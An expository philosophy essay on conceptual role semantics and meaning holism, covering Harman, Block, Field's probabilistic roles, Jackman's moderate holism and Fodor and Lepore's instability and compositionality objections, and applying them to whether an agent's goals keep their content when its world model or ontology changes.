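# Conceptual role semantics, meaning holism and the stability of values when a world model changes

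## What does it mean to say that a concept's meaning is its role in thought?

Conceptual role semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of language and mind, according to which a word or concept gets its meaning, wholly or partly, from its role in a thinker's inferences, perception and decisions. These theories bear on values because agents state their values using concepts, and a concept's role can change when the agent's beliefs change.

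Suppose a game warden adopts the goal "Protect the vixens in this valley". Over ten years, the warden learns that foxes carry a parasite harmful to other wildlife, that what looked like one species of fox is really two, and that the valley has no natural boundary. Every annual plan still begins with the same sentence, but is it still the same goal? The same question would arise if the warden were a computer program. Answering it requires an account of what gives "vixen", "protect" and "valley" their meanings, and conceptual role semantics is one such account.

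### Content, attitude and role

A belief, desire or fear consists of an attitude, which is the believing, desiring or fearing, and a content, which is what the person believes, desires or fears. A warden can want some vixens to survive, expect them to survive or doubt that they will, and the content each time is that the vixens will survive. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a belief, desire or fear has its content simply because of the role it plays in cognition.

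Many philosophers think that a state's role in the mind makes it a desire rather than a belief. Conceptual role semanticists make the stronger claim that its role also explains its specific content. As Ned Block (1997) points out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, one can accept the first claim without having a view about what makes a state a desire for one thing and not another.

Block describes conceptual role as a representation's part in the agent's cognitive life. This includes both its actual uses and its possible ones, such as what a thought would have led to if the stimuli or the agent's other states had been different. If happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect is not part of their conceptual role. Block's earlier paper, *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), illustrates the distinction with herring. Their total causal role includes everything they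 eat and everything that eats them, while their culinary role is only the part that involves human dining. Similarly, a representation's conceptual role is only the part of its causal role that involves inference, decision and the like. Its inferential role is narrower still and consists of the inferences alone.

The word "and" is the clearest case. Gilbert Harman worked it through in a 1987 paper, which the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* reproduce in part. Take a concept C that joins two thoughts, P and Q, into a third thought, C(P, Q). C is the concept of conjunction if the thinker finds these moves immediate and obvious:

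- Introduction: from P and Q, infer C(P, Q).
- Elimination: from C(P, Q), infer P; and from C(P, Q), infer Q.

"Immediate" here means that someone who accepts P and Q, and considers whether C(P, Q), will tend strongly to accept it too, unless they give up P or Q instead. Other factors can override this tendency. Harman treats "not" similarly. A thought N(P) is the negation of P if N(P) is obviously inconsistent with P, if anything else obviously inconsistent with P immediately implies N(P), and if anything obviously inconsistent with N(P) immediately implies P. These definitions don't depend on how the symbol looks or sounds, or on finding an object that it names.

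An ordinary word such as "vixen" works in a similar way up to a point. In a simplified example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having the concept means being ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". But the conceptual role also includes links to perception and action. The warden applies the word on seeing a certain kind of animal, and may go out to mend a fence because of a thought with "vixen" in it. The list of inferences also has no obvious end, since it could go on to include that vixens den in spring, take poultry and carry parasites. Nobody has ever written out the whole role of "vixen" in the way that the introduction and elimination rules give the whole role of "and".

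In Harman's view, concepts rather than whole thoughts have roles of this kind. Hardly anyone has ever believed that they have bathed in Coca-Cola, so this belief has no regular role in anybody's thinking, yet its content is definite. That content comes from the concepts in the belief and the way they combine. This is an instance of what philosophers call compositionality, the principle that the parts of a complex expression and their arrangement determine its meaning. The same is true of goals. Perhaps only one agent will ever adopt the goal "Protect the vixens in this valley", but its content still comes from "protect", "vixen", "valley" and the grammar that joins them.

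### Why philosophers hold the theory

Gottlob Frege's argument about identity statements shows that a word's meaning isn't just the thing it refers to. It is the classic motive for seeking another account of meaning, and Fodor and Lepore set it out clearly in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, although they reject the role theory that grew from it. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus. If they also had the same meaning, denying that the Morning Star is the Evening Star would be self-contradictory, and asserting it would be a tautology. In fact, people can sensibly deny it or assert it. Role theorists locate the difference in inference, since one may infer that something rises in the morning from "that is the Morning Star" but not from "that is the Evening Star". Frege's argument doesn't show that role is the whole of meaning, and many role theorists keep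 reference as a second ingredient.

A concept's role also helps explain what people do. Block compares believing "I am in danger of being run over" with believing "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". When Block says them, both sentences are about the same man and the same danger. But if he had forgotten his name, or thought he was Napoleon, he could believe the second and stay standing in the road. Anyone who believes the first will glance at the traffic and jump. Names can make a similar difference. Someone who knows that Cicero gives speeches, but not that Cicero is Tully, can't use that fact to answer a question about Tully. So to predict an agent's behaviour, one usually needs to know how the agent represents a thing as well as which thing it is. Block allows exceptions. If people avoid wide open spaces however they describe them, one can predict that Fred will keep to the street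 without knowing whether he thinks of the square ahead as "Copley Square" or "that".

The main rivals of role theorists explain "cat" by a causal connection between the word and cats. But some words, like "unless", "of", "quickly" and "big", don't name anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), causal accounts seem ill-suited to such words, and their defenders may need a separate theory for them. A role theorist can explain all words in the same way. For instance, part of what "unless" means is that "She will come" follows from "She will come unless it rains" and "It won't rain". Even when a word does have a causal link to things, that link doesn't seem enough to explain its meaning. A thermostat responds differently to different temperatures, but nobody credits it with understanding. A person who has the concept of red also knows that red things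 are coloured and that what is red all over isn't blue.

The motivation for this view most relevant to changing beliefs comes from science. Block notes that "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" have no definitions in independent terms, so students learn the words together, by using them to solve problems. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston, and their word "principle" had a role that no term of modern physics has. To understand them, a modern scientist also has to learn something like that old role. On this view, a large enough change of theory takes some concepts out of use and introduces others.

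### The main versions

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the theory its first systematic form. He sorted the uses of language into moves that enter it (seeing something and reporting it), moves within it (inferring) and moves that leave it (announcing a resolution and acting on it). The inferences include what Sellars called material inferences, which depend on subject matter and not on logical form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* gives the example of inferring "The street will be wet" from "It is raining". For Sellars, the web of such inferences determines an expression's core meaning, so what looks like plain knowledge about rain and streets helps determine what the words mean.

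On Harman's account, a concept's role includes its relations to things in the world. Something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and the relevant objects may lie in the past or the future. On Block's account, the role includes only what is inside the thinker's body, and a second factor, a theory of reference, connects the thinker's terms with things outside. Writers on the subject call Harman's roles "long-armed" and Block's "short-armed", and call the two sides of Block's account narrow and wide content. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Block argues that the part of Harman's role inside the body is the same as his own first factor. If the part outside turns out to be a familiar theory of reference, the accounts differ only in wording.

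Hartry Field made the internal role precise by means of probability. Let p(A | C) be the degree of belief that a person would give to A on the supposition that C. Then two sentences A and B have the same role for that person exactly when

p(A | C) = p(B | C) for every sentence C.

The role of "It is raining" depends on how likely the person thinks rain is, given that the streets are wet, that the sun is out, or even, in Fodor and Lepore's example, that elephants have wings. Field's definition is the only exact one in the group. It fits some kinds of learning better than others, because conditional probabilities describe how evidence shifts belief among hypotheses the thinker already has but not, as Block observes, how the thinker invents new ones.

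Another distinction applies to all of these. *Inferentialism* (Murzi and Steinberger, 2015), a survey of theories that give inference a central role, distinguishes a descriptive from a normative reading. On the descriptive reading, meaning depends on the inferences people make or are disposed to make, while on the normative reading, which Robert Brandom has developed furthest, it depends on the inferences they ought to make. A bad habit of reasoning about foxes can therefore become part of what the warden means by "vixen" on the descriptive reading, whereas on the normative reading a warden who slips into new mistakes still has the old concept. Block left the question open in 1986, and wondered whether a role theorist must include even the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of losses makes a win due. Because so much is open, Block thinks conceptual role semantics is better described as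 a framework than as a theory.

### Atomism, molecularism and holism

The open question that matters most for values is how much of a concept's role is part of its meaning. Philosophers have named three possible positions.

Atomists hold that each concept has its meaning independently of every other, usually through a causal relation to things in the world. A creature could then, in principle, have the concept of a fox and no other concept. Molecularists hold that a concept's meaning depends on a small, privileged set of connections. For example, "kill" is connected to "cause" and "die"; "mother of", "father of" and "child of" are connected to one another; and "vixen" might need only "female" and "fox". Meaning holists hold that the meanings of all our terms depend on one another, so a change in any one changes all the rest. The doctrine covers minds as well as languages. *Holism* (Block,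 1998) formulates it as the view that a belief's content is determined by its place in a whole web of beliefs.

A role theorist can't be an atomist, since a concept needs other concepts to have inferential connections with. Murzi and Steinberger stress that the theory permits holism without requiring it, and that whether it leads to holism depends on which inferences one counts. If all of them count, however indirect, the result is unlimited holism. A role theorist who wants to stay a molecularist needs a reason to count some inferences and not others.

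### Changes of ontology and changes of value

An agent's world model is its overall picture of how things are and how they work. The model's ontology is the set of entities, properties and states the agent uses to describe things. The warden's ontology contains foxes, dens and fences, while a geneticist who studies the same valley may describe it in terms of populations and gene frequencies. Much learning leaves the ontology unchanged. Hearing that a vixen has moved into the north wood, for example, adds one fact to the warden's model. A theory change, by contrast, alters the model's concepts or its central principles. Sellars made a similar distinction between improving generalisations about familiar objects and adding, removing or reconceiving the basic objects. He thought that science goes furthest, by postulating new kinds of basic entities such as subatomic particles and fields. Many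 cases fall between learning one more fact and adopting a new physics, such as discovering that the valley's foxes belong to two species.

A change of theory can remove the things that a goal mentions. An agent is in an ontological crisis when it has stated its goal in an ontology that it no longer accepts. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing on this problem has appeared, uses the example of a believer who loses faith in God. If the believer's aim was to do God's will, that aim refers to nothing in the new world view, and the person must rebuild their preferences from what is left. Artificial agents can face the same problem. Their designers could avoid it by never letting the ontology change, but that would severely limit the agent's usefulness, so in 2011 Peter de Blanc proposed a method for carrying an agent's goals over from an old ontology to a new one.

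Value drift is the more general term for any change over time in what an agent values. The agent's attitude can change, as when the warden tires of foxes and no longer wants to protect them, and an honest warden will say so. The content of the value can also change, as when the warden wants to protect the vixens as much as ever but "vixen" has come to mean something else. This second kind of change may show in which animals the warden helps, but it won't show in the annual plan, where the sentence is the same as before, and the warden will sincerely deny that the goal has changed.

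## How does one changed belief spread to other meanings?

If the whole of a concept's role counts towards its meaning, then learning that foxes carry a parasite changes what the warden means by "valley" as well as by "fox". It even changes what the warden means by words never used in the same thought as "fox".

### From squirrels to Australia

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the October 2026 revision of its entry on meaning holism, uses a chain of four words. "Squirrel" has an inferential link to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". To see the chain at work, suppose that a thinker makes these inferences:

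- from "x is a squirrel" to "x is an animal";
- from "x is a koala" to "x is an animal";
- from "x is a koala" to "x comes from Australia";
- from "x is a squirrel" to "x eats only plants".

One day the thinker sees a squirrel eating a bird's egg, and gives up the inference about plants.

"Squirrel" and "eats only plants" change first, because the thinker no longer makes the inference that connected them. Anyone could see this change in a list of the thinker's inferences, even without knowing what the words mean. "Animal" has lost no inference, since the thinker still infers "x is an animal" from "x is a squirrel". But if "squirrel" has a new meaning, this is now a different inference in the same words. Because the inference is part of the role of "animal", "animal" also has a new role and, on the holist's view, a new meaning. The inference from "koala" to "animal" is then different too,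 which changes "koala". The inference from "koala" to "Australia" in turn changes "Australia", even if the thinker has never had a belief that mentions both squirrels and Australia.

Most chains are shorter than this, because people also have beliefs about what squirrels are not, such as buildings. Jackman's *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism* gives a two-step case. Peter infers "x tends to like cheese" from "x is a dog", and Roger doesn't, so they mean different things by "dog". Both infer "x is not a dog" from "x is a building". Because they mean different things by "dog", these are different inferences, so they also mean different things by "building".

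"Spread" is a metaphor here. The claim is only about which concepts count as the same before and after the belief changes. Nothing has to travel through the thinker's mind, and the thinker needn't think about koalas at all.

Limiting which inferences count toward a word's meaning may not stop a change from spreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* point out that the inferences that do count may still be numerous enough to connect every word with every other. To contain the change, a role theorist would have to count so few inferences that words fall into separate groups, with no counted inference linking one group to another.

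Another way to contain the spread would be to identify inferences by their wording alone. Then "animal" would keep its role in the example, because the wording of the inferences containing it hasn't changed. But an English speaker's "squirrel" and a French speaker's "écureuil" could never have the same role, since the inferences use different words.

### The one-to-one assumption

The argument relies on inferring a change in the meaning of "squirrel" from a change in its role, and on repeating that inference for every later word. Meaning holism is easily confused with the claim that a change in what determines one term's meaning changes what determines the meanings of all the others, but the encyclopedia entry separates the two. Getting from that claim to holism requires assuming that the function from determinants to meanings is one-to-one, so that every difference in the determinants makes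 a difference in meaning. Arguments against atomism and molecularism show at most that the determinants depend on one another, which doesn't establish this assumption.

Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, uses school grades to show how a meaning can depend on many beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. A student's final letter grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but a different mark on one quiz usually leaves the grade unchanged, and two students can both get a B with no scores in common. The function from scores to grades is many-to-one. If the function from beliefs to meanings is too, then someone who comes to believe that elephants are afraid of mice has changed one of the things that determine the meaning of "elephant", but probably not the meaning itself.

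This blocks the first step of the squirrel argument, because "squirrel" has kept its meaning despite losing an inference. The inference from "squirrel" to "animal" is therefore the same as before, and there is no longer any reason to think that "animal" has changed meaning.

The "instability thesis", as Jackman calls it, is the view that any change of attitude towards a sentence changes the meanings of its terms. "Radical" holists, who treat the function as one-to-one, must accept this thesis, but "moderate" holists, who treat it as many-to-one, need not. Jackman credits an earlier discussion of this distinction to Pagin (1997), in *Is Compositionality Compatible with Holism*, where the individuation of meanings is one of three apparent obstacles to combining compositionality with holism.

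Jackman's example of such a function comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on interpretation. Roughly, a speaker's words refer to whatever would make as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible, with the most deeply held beliefs counting most. Suppose someone stops believing that their favourite mug is in the kitchen and starts believing it is in the study. The same objects surely still make most of their "mug" beliefs true, so "mug" still refers to those objects. Or suppose a speaker regularly calls salamanders "lizards". If "lizard" referred to salamanders as well, those remarks would be true, but the speaker's more central belief that all lizards are reptiles would be false, so "lizard" still refers only to lizards.

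Meanings on this account still depend on one another. If an interpreter decides to sort cows by their genes rather than their ancestry, the interpreter has to treat "horse" and the other words for biological kinds the same way. So one change can affect many meanings together, but few changes will.

Dresner gets a many-to-one relation in another way, by modeling semantics on measurement. Two slightly different lengths, for example, could receive the same number when measured with a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account, unlike the Davidsonian one, doesn't confine holism to the question of how words get their meanings.

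These replies show that instability doesn't follow from interdependence alone, but it is less clear whether a conceptual role semanticist can use them. Jackman distinguishes five claims that philosophers tend to run together, ranging from the weak claim that a term has its meaning because it has a certain role to the strong claim that its meaning *is* its role. If the strong claim is true and the whole role counts, any change in a term's role changes its meaning. Jackman concedes that functionalists who hold this view may well have to accept the instability thesis.

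A theorist who says only that roles *determine* meanings can be a moderate holist, but must then explain what the meanings are, as Davidson's followers do in terms of reference. A holist can also loosen the connection between role and meaning only so far, since most arguments for holism start from a tight link between what people mean and how they use their words. Even on moderate holism, one changed belief can sometimes change a meaning, just as a single mark on a quiz can sometimes turn a B into an A.

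### Field's probabilistic roles

Field's 1977 definition of sameness of role lets us calculate how far a change spreads. It in effect treats the role of a sentence A as the function that maps each sentence C to p(A | C).

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, stresses that the role is the whole function, not any single probability. Block also points out that Field was defining sameness of meaning, not meaning itself, and only within one thinker. The restriction to one thinker makes sense because Field's function identifies sentences by their wording.

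Here is an example with three sentences, adapted from one of Block's. Something is moving in the long grass, and the thinker considers "This is a snake", "This is rattling" and "This is dangerous". The thinker's degrees of belief are as if there were 100 equally likely cases:

| What is in the grass | Cases | Dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|
| A rattling snake | 10 | 9 |
| A quiet snake | 30 | 3 |
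| Something else that is rattling | 20 | 2 |
| Something else that is quiet | 40 | 4 |

Overall, "This is dangerous" has a probability of 18/100, or 0.18. Supposing that the thing is a snake raises the probability to 12/40, or 0.3, and supposing that it is a rattling snake raises it to 0.9. The role of "This is dangerous" includes all of these probabilities, along with one for every other supposition the thinker can express.

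### What learning a fact does to the roles

Now the thinker hears a rattle. The standard rule for learning, conditioning, is that someone who learns E should adopt as their new probabilities the old ones on the supposition that E. Writing p′ for the new probabilities:

p′(A | C) = p(A and C | E) / p(C | E) = p(A | C and E)

In the example, this amounts to crossing out the 70 quiet cases. The role of "This is dangerous" changes as follows:

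| Supposition | Before the rattle | After the rattle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| It is a snake | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| It is not a snake | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It is a rattling snake | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It is not rattling | 0.10 | undefined |

The final entry is undefined because the thinker is now certain that the thing is rattling, and the usual definition of conditional probability doesn't allow division by zero.

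The function has changed, so on Field's definition the sentence has a new role. "This is a snake" also has a new role, because its probability on the supposition of danger rises from 0.67 to 0.82. Even sentences that have nothing to do with snakes get new roles. Suppose the thinker gives "Koalas live only in Australia" a probability of 0.8, independently of what is in the grass. Hearing the rattle leaves that at 0.8. But on the supposition "Either koalas live only in Australia or this is not rattling", the probability of the koala sentence rises from 0.8/0.94, or about 0.85, to 1, because the rattle has ruled out "this is not rattling".

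One different value makes the functions different, and we can construct a supposition like this for almost any sentence that the thinker isn't already certain about. So under Field's definition, one changed belief spreads to nearly all other meanings. This result doesn't depend on the chain through "animal" or on the assumption that a familiar sentence has become a different one.

Conditioning can change the role of almost every sentence, but two sentences that had the same role before it still have the same role afterwards. Suppose that "This is a snake" (A) and "This is a serpent" (B) have the same role for the thinker before the rattle. Then p(A | C) = p(B | C) for every sentence C. "C and E" is also a sentence, so p(A | C and E) = p(B | C and E), which means that p′(A | C) = p′(B | C). This leaves open how much it matters that all the functions have changed. Grindrod (2024), in *Distributional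 Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, likewise distinguishes forms of instability in language models and argues that only one of them bears on communication.

Conditioning can also give the same role to sentences that had different ones, which is harder to accept. Before the rattle, "This is a snake" had a probability of 0.4 and "This is a rattling snake" had a probability of 0.1. Afterwards both have a probability of 0.33, and their probabilities are also equal under every other supposition, because the thinker is certain about the rattling. Yet nobody would say that the two sentences now mean the same thing.

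Frege's example has the same problem. Once a thinker becomes certain that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, "The Morning Star is bright" and "The Evening Star is bright" have the same role, so the theory loses the difference that made it attractive. Certainty causes this problem. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule covers evidence that leaves the thinker slightly unsure. Under that rule, as long as no possibility's probability drops to zero, two sentences have the same role after the update if and only if they had the same role before.

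### Initial probabilities and detailed suppositions

A defender of Field's approach could also define roles using p₀, the thinker's initial probabilities before any evidence. The role of A is then the function that takes each C to p₀(A | C). Conditioning changes the thinker's current probabilities but not p₀, so it changes no roles. "This is a snake" and "This is a rattling snake" therefore keep different roles, however strong the evidence of a rattle. The relation between beliefs and meanings is also many-to-one in the way Jackman describes, because thinkers with the same p₀ and different evidence have different beliefs but the same meanings.

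One drawback is that nobody has a record of their initial probabilities. We would have to reconstruct them from how the thinker would respond to various kinds of evidence, and real people's dispositions are probably not tidy enough for that. Two people with different initial probabilities would also still mean different things, however much evidence they later shared.

The choice between current and initial probabilities may be partly up to the theorist. In *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, Carr treats contents as part of a system for measuring people's psychological dispositions, and argues that the line between content and attitude is largely arbitrary. If Carr is right, there may be no further fact about whether the rattle changed the content of "This is dangerous" or only the thinker's confidence in it. Current probabilities give the first description, initial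 probabilities give the second, and the better description is whichever is more useful.

A less demanding way to keep roles stable is to use current probabilities but only the most detailed suppositions. In the table above, the value for a rattling snake stayed at 0.9 because that supposition already included the rattling. In general, a supposition that describes a whole possible situation either includes the new fact or contradicts it, and if it includes the fact, the value can't change.

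Chalmers discusses a criterion of this type in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"* (2011). It uses the credences, or degrees of belief, that an ideally rational version of the thinker would assign to a sentence, given complete descriptions of possible situations. The sentence's meaning changes only if one of these credences goes from high to low or from low to high. Smaller changes in credence leave the meaning the same, so this relation is also many-to-one. The criterion depends on the words in the descriptions keeping their own meanings, a problem Chalmers acknowledges.

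### Why a change of theory is different

Chalmers also has a simpler test, which needs no complete descriptions. Suppose that a fully rational thinker gains total evidence E between two times, and that the content of a sentence S stays the same. Then the thinker's later credence in S should equal the earlier credence in S given E. If it doesn't, either the thinker has been irrational or the content has changed. (Words like "now", which pick out different things at different times, need separate treatment.)

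Chalmers's example is Fred, who says that all bachelors are untidy. Fred then meets a tidy, unmarried man of 25 and says that the man is not a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. Whether "bachelor" has changed its meaning depends on what Fred thought before the meeting. If he already had high credence in "All bachelors are untidy" conditional on such a man existing, then he has always had an odd concept of a bachelor and has merely applied it. If that conditional credence was low, then he has either reasoned badly or changed the concept. With real people, it can be hard to tell which.

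On this test, thinkers update by conditioning when their meanings stay the same. The thinker who heard the rattle followed the rule exactly, so we have no reason to suspect that any content changed, even though nearly all of Field's functions did. I find this the more natural verdict on ordinary learning.

A change of theory can fail to be conditioning when it brings in new vocabulary. A student who has never met Newton's "force", "mass" and "momentum" has no earlier credence in any sentence containing them, and no definitions from which to work one out, so the later credence has nothing to match. The functions for the old sentences also change, because they now have to assign values to suppositions in the new terms.

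A change of theory can also alter conditional probabilities in a way that no available evidence could. Suppose the thinker in the long grass decides that most rattling snakes are harmless mimics, and lowers the probability of danger given a rattling snake from 0.9 to 0.2. Conditioning on a sentence built from "snake", "rattling" and "dangerous" could not have produced this change, because learning such a sentence only rules out some kinds of case. Among rattling snakes, it can rule out the dangerous ones, the harmless ones, both or neither, so the probability of danger becomes 0, becomes 1, is undefined or stays at 0.9.

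A thinker with more words might have managed it, by already having a credence about danger on the supposition that the local snakes are mimics. So the same discovery can be ordinary learning for one agent and a change of theory for another. The warden's discovery of a second species of fox is an example. A warden who had always thought a second species possible, however unlikely, can learn of it by conditioning. For a warden who was certain that every fox in the valley was a red fox, "This is one of the valley's foxes" and "This is one of the valley's red foxes" had the same role, and conditioning cannot give them different roles. That warden has to revise the model in some other way and then decide which of the two sentences the old goal was about.

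## What is Fodor and Lepore's objection, and how strong is it?

If a concept's whole role determines its meaning, the warden who learns about the parasite ends up with new meanings for almost every word. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore find this consequence unacceptable. They give two arguments against role-based meaning in the 1991 paper *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* and, at greater length, in the book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). The instability argument is that the theory has consequences nobody can believe. The compositionality argument is that role theorists can't explain how the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words unless they accept a distinction that many of them reject.

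### The instability argument

Block calls the instability argument "the Old Hat", because it was familiar well before 1991, and illustrates it with rattling snakes. Suppose Ann infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", and Ben doesn't. If every inference contributes to meaning, Ann and Ben mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". So when Ann says "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and Ben says "No, they aren't", he hasn't denied what she asserted.

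The same reasoning applies if we compare Ann with herself a week later. She used to accept the sentence and now rejects it, but its meaning has changed, so she hasn't changed her mind, because there is no one thing that she first believed and then disbelieved. The same problem arises for agreement. Even if Ann and Ben both accept "Rattling snakes are dangerous", they are sure to differ in some other belief about snakes, or about something connected with snakes, and so they accept different things.

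The problem also affects psychology. Thirsty people who believe that there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink from it. This generalisation is useful because many people can have that belief. If no two people ever share that belief, the generalisation applies to at most one person. This is especially awkward for role theorists, who recommend their theory as a way to explain what people do.

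The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two less obvious consequences, one for communication and one for reasoning. Ann can tell Ben something new only if he lacks a belief that she has, but then they don't mean the same by their words. Now suppose Ann works out for the first time that the cellar is dangerous, because there is a rattling snake in it. Her new belief changes the role of "dangerous", so the word means one thing in her premises and another in her conclusion, which makes her argument invalid. She can go through the steps again afterwards with the new meaning throughout, but that isn't how she reached the conclusion.

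Fodor and Lepore concede that a convinced role theorist might accept all this, but hardly anyone has done so without qualification. Pessin (1995, *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*) grants that holism has these problems in principle but argues that it avoids them in practice. Many holists say that Ann and Ben mean similar things and that similarity is enough. Fodor and Lepore reply that nobody can explain the similarity without first assuming that some meanings are the same.

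In his own reply, Block distinguishes narrow content from wide content. Suppose Ann used to say "Toads cause warts" and now denies it. The sentence's narrow content, which depends on its role inside her head, has changed. Its wide content, or truth conditions, hasn't, because the sentence is still true if toads cause warts and false if they don't. Block thinks that we are comparing truth conditions when we say she has changed her mind, but that we may need narrow content to explain why she used to wash her hands after touching a toad. He compares this to the way an architect sorts bathtubs by size and shape, while an accountant sorts them by price and usable life.

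This allows for disagreement and change of mind, though through something other than inferential role. It helps less with psychology. If narrow contents explain behaviour, and no two people share one, the law about thirsty people still applies to nobody. Block can answer that some psychological explanations use wide content, but then narrow content explains less.

Fodor and Lepore also ask what connects a sentence's inferential role to its truth conditions. Why couldn't a sentence have the inferential role of "Water is wet" and yet be true if and only if 4 is a prime number? Block doesn't know whether it could, but points out that anyone who thinks sentences have both roles and truth conditions faces the same question, including Fodor and Lepore. That is fair, but the question is more pressing for Block because he counts role as part of meaning. If role is no part of meaning, a sentence with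 a strange combination of role and truth conditions is only a psychological oddity.

Brandom's reply to instability relies on the normative reading of role, on which Ann and Ben ought to make the same inferences, whatever they actually do. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, answer that people differ about norms as well. If one person thinks it permissible to infer "animal" from "dog" and another doesn't, we have to decide which norms count, just as we previously had to decide which inferences count.

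Brandom could say that the right norms don't depend on anybody's opinion. But some of the inferences he counts as good depend on how the world works, such as the inference from lightning now to thunder soon. Nobody knows all of these, so Fodor and Lepore conclude that if having a concept requires mastering them all, only God has any concepts. The facts also change. As long as platinum costs more per ounce than gold, one ought to infer "x is worth less per ounce than platinum" from "x is gold". If gold became more expensive than platinum, that inference would be bad, but the meaning of "gold" surely wouldn't change.

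### Brown cows and the inconsistent triad

The compositionality argument doesn't depend on what anyone finds believable about disagreement. It starts from three claims that Fodor and Lepore think can't all be true:

1. The meaning of an expression is its inferential role.
2. Meaning is compositional.
3. There is no principled distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences.

An analytic inference is valid solely because of what its words mean. The philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the idea in 1951, and in 1991 Fodor and Lepore wrote that practically everybody agreed with him. They call compositionality non-negotiable because it explains how people understand sentences that are new to them, and why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

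Suppose Ann believes that brown cows are dangerous, and so infers "x is dangerous" from "x is a brown cow". Some of her other inferences from "brown cow" come from the words in it. She can infer "x is a brown animal" because "cow" implies "animal", and "x is not a green cow" because "brown" implies "not green". But neither word implies "dangerous". That inference comes from her belief about brown cows. So the roles of the two words don't seem to determine the role of the phrase. Since the meanings of the words do determine the meaning of the phrase, it follows that meanings aren't roles.

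Fodor and Lepore argue that Field's probabilities don't help. They describe a case in words that is easy to put into numbers. Ann and Ben each believe that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and that ten of the cows are brown.

| | Ann's beliefs | Ben's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cows | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Dangerous brown things | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Dangerous brown cows | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

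For both of them, the probability that a cow is dangerous is 0.02, and so is the probability that a brown thing is dangerous. But the probability that a brown cow is dangerous is 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Ben. No function gives two different results for the same inputs, so the first two probabilities don't determine the third. (Fodor and Lepore's case has only a thinker like Ann. Block objects that a function could turn two low numbers into a high one, which is why Ben is needed.)

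Block's main objection is that these numbers leave out most of the role, because Field's roles cover every supposition. On the supposition "This is brown", for example, "This cow is dangerous" has a probability of 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Ben. The simpler sentence therefore has a different role for each of them, so we should expect them to differ about brown cows.

### Can roles compose after all?

Block makes the same point without probabilities. If Ann infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake", we can put "dangerous if rattling" into the role of "snake". The roles of "rattling" and "snake" then determine the role of "rattling snake", and compositionality is safe. Block sees no reason for a holist to leave this inference out. People infer from and to whole sentences, so the role of a word is only something that theorists construct from the roles of sentences. Block's construction goes like this:

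- The value of a sentence is a pair of sets: the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it.
- The value of a word is the set of the values of all the sentences that contain it.

We can find the value of "Water floats ships" by searching the value of "water" for the pair in which that sentence keeps recurring. Block calls this hyper-compositionality.

Block's account meets the definition of compositionality, but in an odd way, because the value of "water" already contains the value of every sentence about water, including those nobody has thought of yet. Working out what a new sentence means is therefore like looking it up in an infinite list. Block agrees that this doesn't explain how people understand new sentences, but says a purely semantic theory needn't do so, since how people represent and process meanings is a matter for psychology. But Fodor and Lepore insisted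 on compositionality because they wanted to explain how people understand new sentences. Block has shown that roles can compose in the formal sense, but not how a finite mind could use them.

McCullagh's proposal in *Do inferential roles compose?* is closer to something a finite mind could use. The role of "brown" could include a rule that allows the inference from "brown" to "dangerous" wherever "brown" occurs together with "is a cow". A person would need only finitely many such rules, because a brain stores only finitely many beliefs at a time. People who have the words "if" and "and" wouldn't need the special rule. They can believe that if something is brown and a cow then it is dangerous, and the ordinary roles of "if" and "and" allow the inference.

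McCullagh notes that we could equally well attach the rule to "cow". So when Ann learns that brown cows are dangerous, it is arbitrary whether "brown" or "cow" gets the new rule. This is a strange result for someone who wants to know which meanings have changed.

Fodor and Lepore answered the "dangerous if rattling" proposal in their book. They say that if every inference is part of a word's meaning, then every inference is analytic, and that this idea is "perfectly mad". Block asks what is wrong with it. If the problem is that Ann and Ben could no longer disagree about snakes, this is the instability argument again. If the problem is that "dangerous" isn't part of the meaning of "rattling snake", Fodor and Lepore have assumed that holism is false, which is what they needed to show. They also can't dismiss all talk of analytic inferences as confused, because they accept that the inference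 from "brown cow" to "brown" is analytic. Block seems to be right that the brown cow example gives a committed holist no independent reason to abandon holism.

Brandom gives up compositionality in favor of a recursive semantics, in which the meanings of all the expressions at one level of complexity, not only those of an expression's own parts, determine the meanings at the next level up. Negation is an example. In Brandom's logic, the meaning of a sentence consists of what is incompatible with it, and a claim is incompatible with "not P" when it entails P. To find out which claims entail P, one has to know what is incompatible with those claims as well as what is incompatible with P, and those claims aren't parts of "not P". Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, confirm that the meanings of the parts and connectives alone don't determine the meaning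 of a complex sentence in this system. Brandom holds that speakers can still work their way up from simple sentences to complex ones, and that this is enough to explain how they learn a language.

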